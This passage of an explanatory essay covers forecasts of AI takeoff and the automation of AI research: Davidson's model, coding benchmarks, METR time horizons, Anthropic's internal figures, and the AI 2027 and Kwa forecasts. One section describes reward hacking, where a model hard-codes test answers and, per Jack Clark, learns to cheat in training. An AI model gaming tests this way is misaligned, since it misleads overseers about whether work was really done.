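Davidson points out that people have often found simple ways to automate large amounts of work, a pattern that could favour the rest of the economy over research. He suggests that they may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, without getting close to machines that could do all of them. AI might similarly automate a fifth of today's cognitive work with methods that are little use for research. Davidson offers this as a reason takeoff might be slow. It also seems a reason to doubt that research must be automated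 early, since an invoice-processing system can save a lot of labour without helping anyone invent a better model.

### What a 20% share of tasks would do

Davidson made two guesses about what share of the cognitive tasks in AI R&D AI will have automated by the time it can readily automate 20% of such tasks in the whole economy. His conservative guess was 20%, which would make AI R&D progress about 1.3 times as fast. His more aggressive guess was 40%, which would make it about 1.8 times as fast. He thought there was a 15% chance that the effect would be smaller than the first guess and a 30% chance that it would be larger than the second.

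In the conservative guess, the two shares are equal, so research is not automated first. Automating research first raises the speed-up at that point in the takeoff from 1.3 to 1.8.

Both figures are close to what a very simple calculation gives. If AI automates a share *x* of equally important tasks, and the same number of people spread out over the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of

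1/(1 − *x*)

If 100 researchers are divided equally among ten tasks, each task has ten people. When AI takes over two of the tasks, the twenty people who did them join the other eight. Each remaining task then has 12.5 people, so the team works 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as fast. If AI takes over four tasks, each of the other six has about 16.7 people, and the team works 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 times as fast.

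In this simple case, AI only has to keep up with the people, but a company could run far more copies of an AI system than it has employees. That would raise output further, up to a ceiling like the one in Tadepalli's later model. With Davidson's best guess about how well one task can make up for another, the maximum speed-up is the simple factor raised to the power of 3, compared with about 2.6 in Tadepalli's model.

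| Share of AI R&D tasks automated | Simple case, 1/(1 − *x*) | Davidson's guess | Maximum, 1/(1 − *x*)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | about 1.3 | 1.95 |
| 40% | 1.67 | about 1.8 | 4.6 |

Davidson's guesses are therefore cautious relative to his own formula. He assumes that automation helps mainly by freeing people for the remaining tasks, and that having huge numbers of AI workers on the automated tasks adds little more. The speed-ups are also temporary unless automation continues, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

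The full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) offers another way to judge whether these shares are large. In a simplified version without strong bottlenecks, research input is

*I* = *L*^(1−*f*) × *C*^*f*

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute running AI researchers and *f* is the share of tasks that AI does. The growth rate of *I* is then (1 − *f*) times the growth rate of *L*, plus *f* times the growth rate of *C*. Davidson expected spending on human software research to grow by about 25% a year once investors had recognised the potential of AI, and effective compute to grow by about 100%. AI's contribution, *f* × 100%, therefore reaches 25% when AI does a quarter of the tasks.

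Hiring more people matters more than automation until AI can do a quarter of AI R&D. Davidson thought that bottlenecks would raise this threshold, perhaps to about 35%. He had two guesses for how much of AI R&D AI can do when it can do 20% of the economy's tasks. If it can do 20%, people still account for most of the growth in research. If it can do 40%, AI is already the main source of growth, even though it still can't do four-fifths of cognitive work elsewhere.

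### When the clock starts

The order also affects how long the takeoff seems to last. Davidson gave two sets of probabilities for its length, both assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. The first set is for the time from AI that can automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. The second is for the time from AI that can automate 20% of AI R&D to AI that can automate all of it.

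| Length of takeoff | Measured by the economy's tasks | Measured by AI R&D tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Takeoff looks slower when measured by AI R&D than by the whole economy, because the count starts earlier. Suppose that AI can do a fifth of AI R&D in 2030, a fifth of the economy's tasks in 2032, and all of both in 2035. Takeoff would last five years by the AI R&D measure but three by the economic measure, which leaves out the slow first two years.

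Davidson gives a 25% chance that AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it within a year. Part of the explanation for such a short takeoff is that AI may already be doing most of AI R&D when that year begins.

Davidson described all these probabilities as "very much in flux" and "not robust". They depend heavily on how hard it is to build AI that can do everything. If doing so takes about 10³¹ operations with 2020 algorithms instead of his median of 10³⁶, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, measured by the economy's tasks, rises from 25% to 40%.

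### How much the order matters to the result

Open Philanthropy's summary gives the estimated length of takeoff at each stage of the modelling, so readers can see how much Davidson's research-first assumption affects the estimate.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate, with human investment only | about 8 years |
| Full model, with human investment only | about 12 years |
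| Adding automation by AI | about 5 years |
| Median after varying the uncertain inputs | about 4 years |
| Allowing AI R&D to be easier to automate than other work | about 3 years |

Letting AI do some of the work takes seven years off the estimate, by far the largest reduction. Letting it do AI R&D earlier than other work takes off only about one more year. Someone who rejected Davidson's order but accepted the rest of his model would still expect a short takeoff, because AI would automate research along with everything else and the feedback loop would still operate.

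Whether AI research is automated first matters less for the typical takeoff than for the chance of a very fast one, which would leave people the least time to react. In Davidson's simulations, takeoffs of under a year happen mostly when the gap in effective compute is small and developers can cross it quickly by spending more, or when AI has already automated a significant amount of AI R&D by the time takeoff starts.

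AI R&D includes chip design as well as software research, but the feedback loop for chips is slower because companies have to manufacture them. Davidson also assumes that about 30% of the input to hardware research is physical equipment, which more thinking can't replace. If AI took over chip design and software research in the same year, software would probably improve before chips did.

### Research that automates before the economy notices

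Davidson expected AI to be used in AI R&D soon after it could do the work, but much later elsewhere. He thought that if developers could keep AI under control, it might take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, while businesses might take about ten years to go from using it in 20% of tasks to using it in over 95%. He expected adoption to be slower because new technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, workers would resist losing their jobs, and people would be reluctant to hand important decisions to machines.

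AI companies' choices could make the difference larger. Davidson thought some companies might use a new system to develop a better one, rather than sell it to other businesses, if they believed they could automate their own research and get further ahead. The economy would then benefit little until they released much more capable systems, whose effects could arrive very quickly.

Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became capable of disempowering humanity. That sum corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he deliberately left out the work AI does inside AI R&D. He thought this unlikely because companies also want revenue and train AI to be useful at ordinary work.

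## Why coding agents changed the expectation

In 2023, Davidson expected AI R&D to be automated first, partly because models had so much code to learn from and programmers get quick feedback. At the time, coding assistants could finish a line or draft a function, but people still did most of the work. Three years later, AI companies report that their models write most of their code, so people who expect research to be automated first can cite results as well as arguments. Nearly all of these results concern programming. How far they apply to the rest of AI research depends on why models got so good at programming in particular.

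### From imitating code to passing tests

Language models first learned to code the way they learned to write English, by predicting the next token in an enormous amount of text. Much of this text was public code, along with manuals and forum answers about it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested Codex, a model of the same type as GPT-3 with extra training on public code. They gave it 164 short programming problems and checked its programs by running tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex wrote at least one correct program for about 70% of them.

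Codex could often write a correct program, but not reliably. Training on public code teaches a model to write what programmers typically write, including their mistakes. Running tests shows which programs work, and developers realised they could use the tests for training as well as scoring. This method is called reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, meaning a reward that a program can compute.

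Suppose a program groups training examples into batches of four but drops any left over. Given 10 examples, it makes two batches and drops the last two examples. A programmer reports the bug and writes two tests, one checking that 10 examples produce three batches and the other that eight produce two. The faulty code divides by four and rounds down, so it fails the first test and passes the second.

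A model might try to fix this by always adding one more batch. Ten examples then correctly produce three batches, but eight also produce three instead of two, so the fix fails the second test. Another attempt rounds up instead of down and passes both tests. The reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise.

In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training program calculates

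*A* = *r* − *m*

where *r* is the reward for one attempt and *m* is the average reward for all of them. If two attempts out of eight pass, *m* is 0.25, so *A* is 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The program then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, in proportion to *A*. Nobody has to read the code. But if all eight attempts fail, *A* is zero for every one of them and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which is what training on public code had produced.

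A program that simply returned 3 for ten examples and 2 for eight would earn full marks without fixing anything. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that cheating is sometimes the best way for a model to succeed in a training exercise, and that the model then learns to cheat.

Developers also began to let models run the code that the models had written. A coding agent can open files, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, over many steps. In the batch example, an agent that had added the extra batch would see from the test that its code produced three batches instead of two, and could fix the mistake before anyone looked at the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how this changed work at the company. Until 2025, staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into their own files. Agents then began to edit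 whole files, and by 2026 they could run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

### A research idea has no test suite

Suppose a researcher suggests showing a model its training examples in a different order. Nobody can write down the correct answer in advance. A trial on a small model might take an afternoon, but an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. The company might find out only months later, when it trains its next big model. By then it will have changed many other things, so even a good result might have little to do with the new order.

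A developer can score thousands of bug fixes in a day, but a company trains only a few of its largest models in a year. In Cotra's formula, a bug fix has a horizon of minutes, while a research idea can have a horizon of months. There are also far fewer past research decisions than programs to learn from.

Some research is much easier to score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Making training more efficient is part of AI research, but speed is easy to measure. Clark similarly argues that work on kernels, the code that maps a model's calculations onto its chips,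 is unusually suitable for AI because it has "easily verifiable rewards."

So machines are good at whatever a computer can check quickly, which includes most engineering and some research, much as Cunningham and colleagues expected. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* already thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they expected near-term automation to focus on coding. Most also predicted that AI R&D would speed up significantly once AI could solve the engineering tests that existed then.

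### SWE-bench, from 2% to retirement

The best known of these tests was SWE-bench, released in 2023. It gives a model the code of a real software project and a real bug report. The model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass, including those that passed before the change. Claude 2, the best model when SWE-bench launched, solved 1.96% of the problems. Clark reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in 2026.

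The improvement is very large, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The later one is for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after people had checked them for errors. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that even this version was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In the batch example, a test might require a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix would fail. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

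These findings make very high scores harder to interpret. At least 82 of the 500 problems had faulty tests. A model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30 problems, so it must pass at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed correctly what the tests required, or it may have remembered the answers. Models clearly became far better at fixing bugs between 2023 and 2026, but SWE-bench can no longer measure by how much.

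### How long a task can a model do?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The first five figures below come from Clark and the last from Anthropic.

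| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, since the figure is the time a person would need. It also doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with 12-hour tasks, because it fails half of them. METR's curve has the form

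*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Both figures fit the curve if *k* is about 0.58. The same curve would then give 95% success only for tasks that take a person about two minutes. A curve fitted to so few tasks is a poor guide to its own extremes, but anyone who wants to delegate work without checking it should clearly pay less attention to the headline figure.

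The tasks are a more serious limitation. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR favours software engineering because success is easy to define and agents can check their own work. Time horizons therefore measure progress on the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do. Long tasks are also scarce. A revision in January 2026 raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR still considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

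According to Anthropic, the time horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of this, though less than some people expected. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says its author had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by mid-2025. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow again once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending, because companies will no longer be able to increase that share so quickly. Several forecasts of automated AI research extend the time-horizon trend, so their accuracy depends on whether the trend continues and whether long software tasks resemble research.

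### What the companies report about themselves

Benchmarks can't show whether AI companies rely on these models in their own research, so outsiders have had to learn this almost entirely from what the companies publish.

By Anthropic's count, Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic suspects that this estimate is also too high.

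Such polls warrant caution. Anthropic used an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) concluded that the survey was weak evidence about risk. METR objected to the small sample and to how Anthropic framed the questions, and noted from its own earlier research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

How much more research would eight times as much code produce? In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa applied standard economic models to Anthropic's figure. In one of them, research output is

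*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1−*β*)

where *C* is code, *N* is all other research work and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If *β* is one half, and AI helps only with coding, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research. Kwa found that every model he tried implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive.

This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. AI may write longer programs, or programs that nobody would previously have thought worth writing. Anthropic gives examples of such programs, including exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs, which are useful but probably less valuable than the work its engineers had already chosen to do. One reader of Kwa's note objected that a company might test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. The conclusion is Kwa's own, and others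 at METR disagree.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research work, including work other than coding, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that AI "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, AI either led or did large parts under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured. Anthropic compiled the index from internal documents and Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings, so the 26% is not an independent estimate.

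Clark quotes OpenAI's goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. The word "intern" suggests an assistant who works on questions someone else has chosen, whereas a researcher would also have to choose the questions. Both milestones are goals, not evidence of how much of its research OpenAI has already automated.

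### How much faster is AI research going?

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express, they found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

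METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain. If that figure and the estimated size of the acceleration are both right, AI had raised the pace of progress to roughly 1.7 times its earlier rate, and other causes had contributed the rest of the increase.

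That is a large effect, but much smaller than the eightfold increase in code, or the twelvefold gain in productivity that staff using the newest internal model reported in Slack polls. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company's progress would have sped up by less, because better programming doesn't provide more computing power for experiments, and somebody still has to choose which experiments to run. A company can therefore make real gains in coding, and even automate most of it, without automating most of what determines its progress.

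METR also learned that AI contributes to Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, broadly agreed. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

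The assessment is still the best evidence available on how much AI speeds up AI research, but readers can't check it properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR accepts no payment for its work, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it free access to models. METR also acknowledged that the capabilities index consists of easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. A model could improve much less on tasks that developers can't score.

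### When nobody supplies the score

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how much agents can do once people have supplied a score. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% after a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computation.

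However, people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents worked towards a high score on a small problem and achieved it, but their method did not transfer cleanly to a full-scale model.

Without a score, agents could fail in a way that better programming wouldn't fix. If a company gave its agents only a research question and asked for a paper, they might write working code and run every experiment correctly, yet specialists might still reject the paper because the experiments didn't answer the question or the answer wasn't worth knowing.

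Agents that are poor at choosing what to investigate could still have produced the acceleration that METR found. A company can move faster by giving its researchers better tools, even if the tools get no better at making that choice.

PostTrainBench falls somewhere in between. Agents have to improve a small language model by training it further, which is a large part of what AI companies do. They can measure the result, but they have to choose the data and methods themselves. Clark reports that the best agents scored between 25% and 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions produced by the models' developers. He expects such scores to rise quickly, as they have on most earlier benchmarks. Scores on CORE-Bench, which requires agents to reproduce published results from the original code and data, rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. But reproducing a result also has a known answer,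 so rapid progress was always more likely there than in original research.

### Which parts of AI research are automated?

The percentage of code AI writes and the length of tasks it can complete leave out much of what AI researchers do, as *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out. Running a single well-defined experiment is different from coordinating five projects at once, with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success. The official O\*NET database is little help because it describes the work of computer scientists in only 15 tasks, the first of which is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Frey and Osborne used the same database when they gave this occupation a 1.5% chance of automation.

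Epoch's researchers drew up their own list of over sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) names the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The researchers rated how far AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0 AI adds nothing, at 2 it assists, at 3 it does large parts of the task under close direction, at 4 it leads, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement. Anthropic adopted this scale for its own index.

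Sorting the results from Anthropic and Clark into these categories gives a rough picture of where automation has got to:

| Category | What AI has done | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Often proposed a better next step in sessions that had gone off course | Choose problems and set priorities |
| Design | Designed every experiment in one safety project | Chose that project's problem and scoring |
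| Build | Wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Direct and review the work |
| Run | Found the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs | Pointed the agent at the problem |
| Analyze | Reproduced published results from existing code and data | Decide which results to trust |

Build is the furthest along. Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now roughly as good as their own, and people increasingly read code instead of writing it. Run may be close behind. Claude took about two hours to diagnose the crashing jobs, which would have taken an engineer two or three days.

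The evidence for Decide is much weaker than it may appear from the table. Anthropic asked models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen an unproductive direction. Claude Opus 4.5 made the better suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. But the test included only moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. It also covered only the next step in an investigation, not whether the investigation was worth starting. Anthropic accepts that people are still better at research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

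None of these measures covers Communicate, and some of that work may never need automating. Epoch points out that AI systems might have no use for the memos human researchers write for one another. Epoch's list describes how people do AI research today, and machines could make progress in ways it leaves out. The ratings are also subjective, and nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress accelerated dramatically.

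Anthropic and Clark both argue that the missing judgement may matter less than it seems. Big ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is increasingly good at this work. In May 2026, Clark didn't think AI could invent radically new ideas, but he expected it could improve itself without them, though more slowly. Their argument is plausible for the routine part of progress but less convincing for choosing what to scale up next. A wrong choice can waste months of a company's computing power, and faster programming doesn't make the choice any better.

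The evidence is therefore strong for the software engineering within AI research, and by 2026 it was hard to argue that this work would be among the last to be automated. For AI research as a whole, the evidence is partial because it covers only experiments that are already specified and problems that already have a scoring method. There is little evidence for science in general. Clark's examples of AI contributing to new discoveries came mainly from mathematics and computer science, and he said these fields might be exceptions.

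Coding results don't show that AI research will be automated before accountancy. METR measures how long a task models can complete, but its tasks are mostly software, and no comparable series exists for bookkeeping or legal work. Much of that work also has checkable answers, so the training methods that produced coding agents might work there too once developers build the training tasks. AI companies started with code because they had the data and the tests, and because they were the first users of the agents they built.

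## Forecasts that start from automated coding, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 Davidson allowed for the possibility that AI R&D is somewhat easier to automate than other work, which shortened his estimate of takeoff by about a year. By 2025 some of the best-known forecasts began with a date for the automation of coding inside an AI company and derived the dates of later events from it.

In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) extended the trends in training compute and algorithms, each improving about tenfold every two years, and added the gains from turning chatbots into agents. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of copies of the AGI could then automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress, a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, in a year or less.

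According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, Aschenbrenner's central claim is that AI progress can speed up enormously once machines do AI research, even if they don't do everything else. Cotra had argued much the same in 2022. But Aschenbrenner's machine researcher is a "drop-in remote worker", which could presumably do a company's accounts as well. Research seems to come first in his forecast because companies would use the machines for it first, not because other desk work is harder to automate.

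The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo (another former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland and others, made coding a separate milestone. A superhuman coder comes first, then a superhuman AI researcher, then a superintelligent AI researcher, and finally AI far better than people at virtually all cognitive work. To qualify as superhuman, the coder had to match a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, but 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

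For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would take without AI, then how much AI would speed them up. If people needed four years and AI made research eight times as fast, the gap would take six months. The forecast dates therefore depended heavily on when the superhuman coder arrived. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated that date partly by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, with a median doubling time of about 4.5 months.

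### How time horizon dates the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, replaced these calculations with a single simulation in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The simulation's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It would have to get as much coding done with 5% of the company's computing power as the staff could without AI. This milestone is much less demanding than the superhuman coder.

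To estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, the forecaster chooses the time horizon it would need and works out when AI will reach that horizon. Suppose it must have an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. The record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, so the horizon would have to double a little over ten times. At four months per doubling, that takes about three and a half years and gives a date in late 2029.

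The actual model links the horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar, so the forecast date becomes later if companies buy chips more slowly and earlier if AI speeds up research. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect each doubling to be easier than the last. They reason that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would require an infinite time horizon, and that doubling at a steady rate would never produce one. If each doubling in the example took 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach the one-year horizon after about 27 months instead of 42, and an infinite horizon after 40 months.

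In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa points out that changing the one parameter that controls this assumption could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The required horizon is also a guess. Kokotajlo himself has asked whether a horizon of a month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years.

### Research taste instead of a share of tasks

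Davidson measured the automation of AI R&D by the share of its tasks that AI could do. The AI Futures Model uses such a share only for coding. For the rest of software research, it uses AI's research taste relative to that of human researchers. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable.

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. Even if automated coders prepared 1,000, it could still run only 100. If a median researcher chooses the experiments and each is worth one unit, the month yields 100 units. Lifland estimated in 2025 that a top researcher's experiments were worth about 3.7 times as much, so the same chips would yield about 370 units if a top researcher chose. Once coding is automated, the company has more to gain from choosing better experiments than from writing code faster.

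The next milestone is therefore a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all the coding and matches the company's best researcher in research taste. How soon it arrives depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves. The project estimated the rate of improvement from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. This evidence is indirect, and few people have tried to measure research taste itself.

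In a later update, the AI Futures Project cites some direct evidence. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on verifiable tasks. If that held for research in general, taste might not lag far behind coding. But taste matters most where nobody can verify the answer quickly, and the results don't cover that work.

The model also estimates whether better taste alone could make progress accelerate once AI does all the research. The test is *b*, the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous one took. In AI 2027's model it was

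*b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

where *r*, as before, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. That model used values of *r* between about 1.6 and 2.8, so *b* was around 0.7. If the first doubling took six months, the next would take about four, and the whole infinite series would fit into 20 months, unless progress reached some physical limit first.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model gives a *b* of 1.2, so taste alone wouldn't sustain an acceleration, though it would in 38% of simulations. More computing power also helps, and the model gives a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, manufacturing and the wider economy.

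### Three to five years later, then sooner again

The AI Futures Model put full coding automation later than AI 2027's model had. With Lifland's median settings, the time-horizon version of the old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings got easier and September 2028 if they didn't. The new one gave December 2031. The project breaks down the larger gap, of about five years, as follows:

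| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as an input | 1 year |

The two-year item came partly from a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, when much of the gain actually fades as ideas get harder to find. It also assumed too much help from partly capable AI, and a bug caused about half of that excess.

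These corrections weakened the feedback loop in the years before full automation, when AI can do some of the research but people do the rest. They did not change the order of the milestones. The project reports that better modelling changed its forecast dates more than new evidence did.

New evidence then led to earlier forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR revised its measurements and tested newer models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple calculation above, his two changes make the date about two years earlier.

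Some of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland can't be traced to a model parameter. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that the biggest difference outside the model is "vibes". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents is heading toward an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it is slower.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method that doesn't use time horizons. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. The time until the Automated Coder is then

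*t* = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

where *u* is uplift today, *U* is the uplift an Automated Coder would give and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates are 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for *d*, which give about 21 months. If AI currently speeds programmers up by only 4%, which he considers roughly the lower bound, the answer is still under four years.

The doubling time is harder to trust because it rests largely on only two surveys in which Anthropic staff estimated their own uplift. Kokotajlo reasonably argues that a constant exaggeration wouldn't explain growth this fast, but the earlier survey was of the company's heaviest users of Claude Code.

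A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and all three give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this agreement encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters admit that they may have subconsciously favoured estimates that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the update, trusted the result less. His settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%. All these forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or a new law would delay the dates.

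### A model with eight parameters

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was hard to understand and too sensitive to time horizon. In February 2026 he published a version with eight. Its main equation is

*S*′ = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1−*β*)

*S* is the efficiency of AI software and *S*′ is how fast it improves. *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set the returns to labour and computing power, and *β* sets how quickly progress gets harder. As in the simple calculation for Davidson's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating 99% of the tasks puts 100 times as many people on each remaining task.

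The automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. In the middle of Kwa's range, multiplying effective compute by about 17 raises the share from 50% to 73%. Multiplying it by 17 again raises the share to 88%, and reaching 99% takes between four and five such steps in total. He puts growth at the start of 2026 at fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for computing power, or 13-fold together. At that pace, going from 50% to 99% would take about five years. The full simulation also includes slower growth in chips and faster research as automation spreads. Its median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032 in Kwa's summary and mid-2032 further down.

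METR's note describes several of its assumptions as deliberately conservative. It assumes that AI never automates the last fraction of a task list, that abundant automated work can't make up for a shortage of human work, and that superhuman taste gives no extra boost. Under these assumptions, research output still grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

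That conclusion is too strong for what supports it. Kwa chose the S-curve because it is the simplest available, and it implies that more compute would automate the last tasks as easily as the middle ones. If the work remaining at 90% automation is mostly deciding what to investigate, it could be much harder to automate than coding. Kwa treats early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding requires, so his model can't represent this difference. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

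### Separate dates for research and the economy

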